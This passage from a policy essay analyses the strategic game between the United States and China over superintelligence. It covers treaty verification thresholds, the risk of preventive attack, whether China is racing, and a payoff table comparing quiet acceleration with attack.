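They conclude that the United States and China are in a "trust dilemma", another name for the stag hunt, and that a treaty could therefore work even if verification is far from perfect. Their illustration gives each state 10 for mutual restraint and 1 for a race. If only one state builds superintelligence, one state gets 2 and the other gets 0. The game is a stag hunt only if the state that builds gets the 2. (Read in the usual order, their table gives the 2 to the state that holds back, which would make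 restraint the best choice whatever the rival did.) A state that builds while its rival holds back then gets 8 less than it would from mutual restraint, and a state that holds back while its rival builds gets 1 less than it would from racing. The alarm threshold is therefore 8/9, or 89%.

With a threshold that high, even poor inspectors would be good enough. But another example in the same paper implies a much lower threshold. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers just as disastrous, whether China loses control or comes to dominate. The United States therefore builds, and would hold back only if it put the chance of China building superintelligence below 10%.

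The two thresholds differ because the examples make different assumptions about how much building would help a state whose rival was also building. In the table it hardly helps, because racing is nearly as bad as losing a race. In the second example it reduces the chance of disaster from certainty to 10%. If the United States still saw a 15% chance after inspections that China was building, it would keep the treaty in the first case and break it in the second. The claim that verification could be far from perfect holds only if leaders believe that racing would not save them.

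### Whether the leader or the laggard would attack

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Burdette and Demelash identify the conditions that push states towards preventive attack and apply them to the development of general AI. They find war unlikely, and think a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on general AI than to prevent a rival from getting one.

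There are good reasons to expect this difference. A state that was behind would have to attack a nuclear power based on an uncertain report about a technology nobody had yet seen work. A state that already had general AI would know what it could do, and might be able to use it to disable the rival's programme with less risk of retaliation.

If Burdette and Demelash are right, the most dangerous time would come just after a breakthrough, when the leading country had to decide whether to let the other catch up. With a lead of three months, it would have to decide quickly, and it would be protecting its supremacy as well as its safety.

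But the two kinds of attack are connected. If Chinese leaders expected the United States to attack their programme after gaining a monopoly, they would have a stronger reason to act before it gained one. An American promise to let China catch up would face the commitment problem Fearon described.

Jack Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in *Import AI 430* that the AI race makes war more likely "if people believe in powerful AI". He thinks this creates a dilemma for people who advise governments. Telling leaders how much AI could change the world may make them more willing to attack, but leaving them uninformed means hoping that powerful AI brings stability when it arrives.

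Rendall and colleagues write that leaders who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are less likely to start a preventive war over it, but also likely to underestimate the danger of losing control. An adviser who wanted to reduce both dangers would have to persuade leaders that the technology could be catastrophic for whoever built it. In Two Moonshots, the participants who emphasised that kind of danger were the ones who favoured an accord.

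Rendall and colleagues are uncertain about the risk of war. They doubt that cyberattacks could eliminate a rival's AI programme, and find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Either country might take a similar risk if the other's leading AI systems were evidently improving themselves very quickly.

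A war could also start even if neither country set out to stop the other's AI programme. Taiwan makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips, so an AI race would make the existing dispute over the island more dangerous. Secret cyberattacks could add to the danger by leaving one side weaker than it realised, so that both sides entered a crisis expecting to win.

### Whether China is already racing

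An American official who heard that China had started a crash programme would interpret the report in light of what China already seemed to be doing. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing. They do not see the secrecy and technology controls that characterised the nuclear arms race. Delaney describes Chinese scepticism about language models, which also makes a crash programme less likely.

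The United States has not always acted like a country in such a race either. It has repeatedly loosened its export controls on AI chips, for example by allowing Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government convinced that China was months from a decisive capability would be unlikely to let it buy chips that could help it get there.

All this is weak evidence about the future. An American programme could provoke China to race, as Rendall and colleagues warn, and Chinese scepticism could disappear quickly if an American company appeared to prove it wrong. Delaney suggests that China might by then have spent its effort on other designs, perhaps ones that needed less computing. China could be far behind if language models turned out to be enough, or surprisingly close if one of its own designs worked.

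### Speeding up without telling anyone

Katzke and Futerman, Burdette and Demelash, and much of the debate about MAIM concentrate on whether a frightened government would attack. It could much more easily speed up its own programme and say nothing. Abraham and colleagues model the choice to accelerate but not the choice to attack. A government that received a worrying report would have to compare both options.

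Suppose we measure a government's losses against keeping its present pace when its rival is not about to make a breakthrough. A mistaken attack leads to a loss of 300 because it might start a war. An attack on a real programme leads to a loss of 400, which is 100 more because the attack might fail.

| | No breakthrough coming | Breakthrough coming |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep the present pace** | 0 | 1,000 |
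| **Speed up quietly** | 10 | 700 |
| **Attack** | 300 | 400 |

The government does best to keep its present pace if it puts the chance of a breakthrough below about 3%, to speed up if it puts the chance between 3% and 49%, and to attack if it puts the chance any higher. If it could not speed up, it would attack at anything above 33%, so having that option makes war less likely. The government would speed up at the president's estimate of 17% after the alarm, but it would already have done so at the earlier estimate of 5%.

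Restraint could therefore collapse even if those who find war unlikely are right. The loss from speeding up by mistake is small in the table because the two countries have no treaty to destroy. An American government could adopt every measure that participants in Two Moonshots suggested for speeding up American companies and still keep to the Shenzhen understanding and leave the safety channel open. A Chinese government could do the same for its own companies.

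A race could also encourage companies to spend less time testing new systems. Rendall and colleagues expect it to take time, money and people away from safety research, and to make cooperation on that research harder. They quote Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's warning that officials might tolerate a "double-digit risk of losing control" if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

The small loss in the table does not account for the rival's response. The Soviet Union began new work on the hydrogen bomb within days of Truman's public announcement in 1950. If a government instead sped up in secret, its rival would have nothing to react to at first. Then one of that government's companies might release a model months earlier than expected, and the rival's intelligence service could reasonably report a breakthrough.
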